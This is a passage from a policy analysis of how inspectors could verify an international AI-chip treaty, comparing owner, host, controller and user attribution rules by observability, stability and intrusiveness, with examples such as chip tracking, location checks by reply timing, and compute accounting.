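Following new chips from the factory would be easier. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore record each chip before its first sale and trace it to a data center. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Tracking from the factory would help less with chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. The 20.2 million total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents, so it probably measures computing power rather than physical chips.

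A server in a known place could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometers away. That is precise enough to tell Texas from Abu Dhabi, but not Johor from Singapore. Anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the declared location while the real chip was elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart write that the method probably needs better chip security and would work only with new chips or with a second processor added to existing ones.

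Location is slow to change because moving a large cluster takes weeks, and cameras or power records would probably show that something had happened. The main obstacle is access, because inspectors need the host government's permission to enter the country and the company's cooperation to enter the server halls.

### Proving title and control

Under the owner rule, inspectors must establish which legal entity owns each chip and where that entity is registered. Many countries have public registers of companies but not of chips, so inspectors would have to work from invoices, sale contracts, company accounts and loan documents, then match the serial numbers in them to the machines on site. They would need help from the owner's home state to get the documents and from the host state to see the machines.

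A company could backdate a sale to get chips out of a country's total before the count. It could also sign a genuine sale and a secret agreement to reverse it a month later. Inspectors would find it hard to detect either trick from the sale contract, since both parties did sign it. Even honest sales would complicate the count, because title to 100,000 chips can change in a day.

The parties could reduce the uncertainty by counting each chip toward the home state of the company named in a treaty register. Attributing a chip would then be trivial, but a company could still keep its chips out of its home state's count by registering them to a foreign subsidiary.

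The controller rule requires inspectors to trace the legal owner to its ultimate parent. At each level they would ask who holds the shares, who appoints the directors, and whether any agreement gives someone else the final say. For private companies, they might also have to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company even if its shares are in other names.

The industry's concentration would make this less laborious. Five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and all five are listed on stock exchanges and publish accounts. Once inspectors had confirmed which subsidiaries belonged to those five, they could spend most of their time on the other owners.

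Joint ventures would take up much of that time. Epoch AI notes that some of xAI's data centers may have other owners and that Meta's planned Hyperion data center will. Inspectors would need the shareholders' agreements to see who had control, but the investors might consider those agreements confidential.

A company could hide its control by using a nominee, a person or firm that holds shares on another's behalf, or by keeping a secret option to buy the business back for a dollar. Inspectors might never find such an agreement unless someone leaked it. The hidden owner also takes a risk, because a nominee with legal title to $3 billion of chips might decide to keep them.

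Control of a large listed company takes months to change and is hard to transfer secretly, whereas a small private holding company can change hands in days. Inspectors can read public filings without anyone's consent, but they may need help from every state in the ownership chain to get private records. If a Cayman Islands company stood between the Irish subsidiary and its American parent, they might need help from three governments. The treaty could put the burden of proof on the company by counting its chips toward the host country until it produced the documents. Hosts would then have a reason to demand the documents before they approved a data center.

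### Proving who used the chips

Under the user rule, inspectors need a record of each customer's use over time. Resellers and idle reservations, both common in Southeast Asia, would make this record harder to compile. Scher and Thiergart propose a form of "compute accounting" that could supply part of it. A data center would keep a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs it declared in another data center that both sides trusted. They would then check whether the remaining unexplained chip time was enough for a prohibited training run.

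The Emirati data center's 100,000 H100s could run for 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the registry accounted for 205 million, the other 11 million would equal about 5,100 chips running continuously. The operator might say that those chips were idle or under repair, and inspectors could compare that claim with the building's power use.

This method would show what the chips did but not for whom. A training run produces the same model whether the French company ordered it for itself or for a Chinese client. Inspectors would need customer contracts, payments, identity checks and login records to identify the user, and they might have to follow a chain of leases. Epoch AI's entry on a planned cluster in Abilene, Texas, describes an arrangement in which Oracle would lease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Inspectors would have to follow the whole chain to learn that the national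 total would not change, because all three companies are American.

Work on verification has focused more on where chips are than on who uses them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them. Seven included a register of chip locations and five included reports on computing use, but only two required computing providers to check their customers' identities.

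The records are also easy to falsify. A customer could use a front company, or a cloud provider could put a false name on a real job. Comparing the logs with electricity use might reveal work the provider left out, but it would not expose a false name on declared work. The customer using a chip can also change within minutes, so quarterly visits would be of little use without continuous logs.

Inspectors would need cooperation from the cloud company and the host government, and sometimes from the customer's home state, whose privacy laws might forbid disclosure. Cloud companies that won't tell researchers how many chips a region has are unlikely to want foreign officials to read their customer lists. An independent auditor could examine the records and publish only the chip-hours for each country, but China and the United States would have to agree on the auditor, and neither could check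 the auditor's figures without asking for the same confidential records.

### Scoring the four rules

The scores below are rough judgments. Observability is how reliably inspectors could establish the fact if someone tried to hide it. Stability is how slowly the fact changes. Intrusiveness is how much access and confidential information inspectors would need, so a low score is better. The scores assume the host cooperates, because most of the more advanced verification methods still need years of development, according to Scher and Thiergart, and physical access can often substitute for them.

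| Rule | Observability | Stability | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Medium: documents can establish title, but companies can backdate sales or sign secret agreements | Low: title to a whole data center can change in a day | Medium: inspectors need sale and loan documents as well as site visits |
| Host | High: inspectors can count declared chips and satellites can find most large sites, though small or well-hidden sites may escape | High: moving a large cluster takes weeks and leaves traces | Medium: inspectors must enter server halls but do not need contracts or customer lists |
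| Controller | Medium to high: five listed companies account for 71 percent of computing power, but joint ventures and nominees are hard to trace | Medium: large takeovers take months, while private holding companies can change hands in days | Medium: public filings settle most cases, but disputed ones require private shareholder agreements |
| User | Low: inspectors can check what a chip did more easily than for whom | Very low: the user can change within minutes | High: inspectors need continuous logs, customer identities and payment records |
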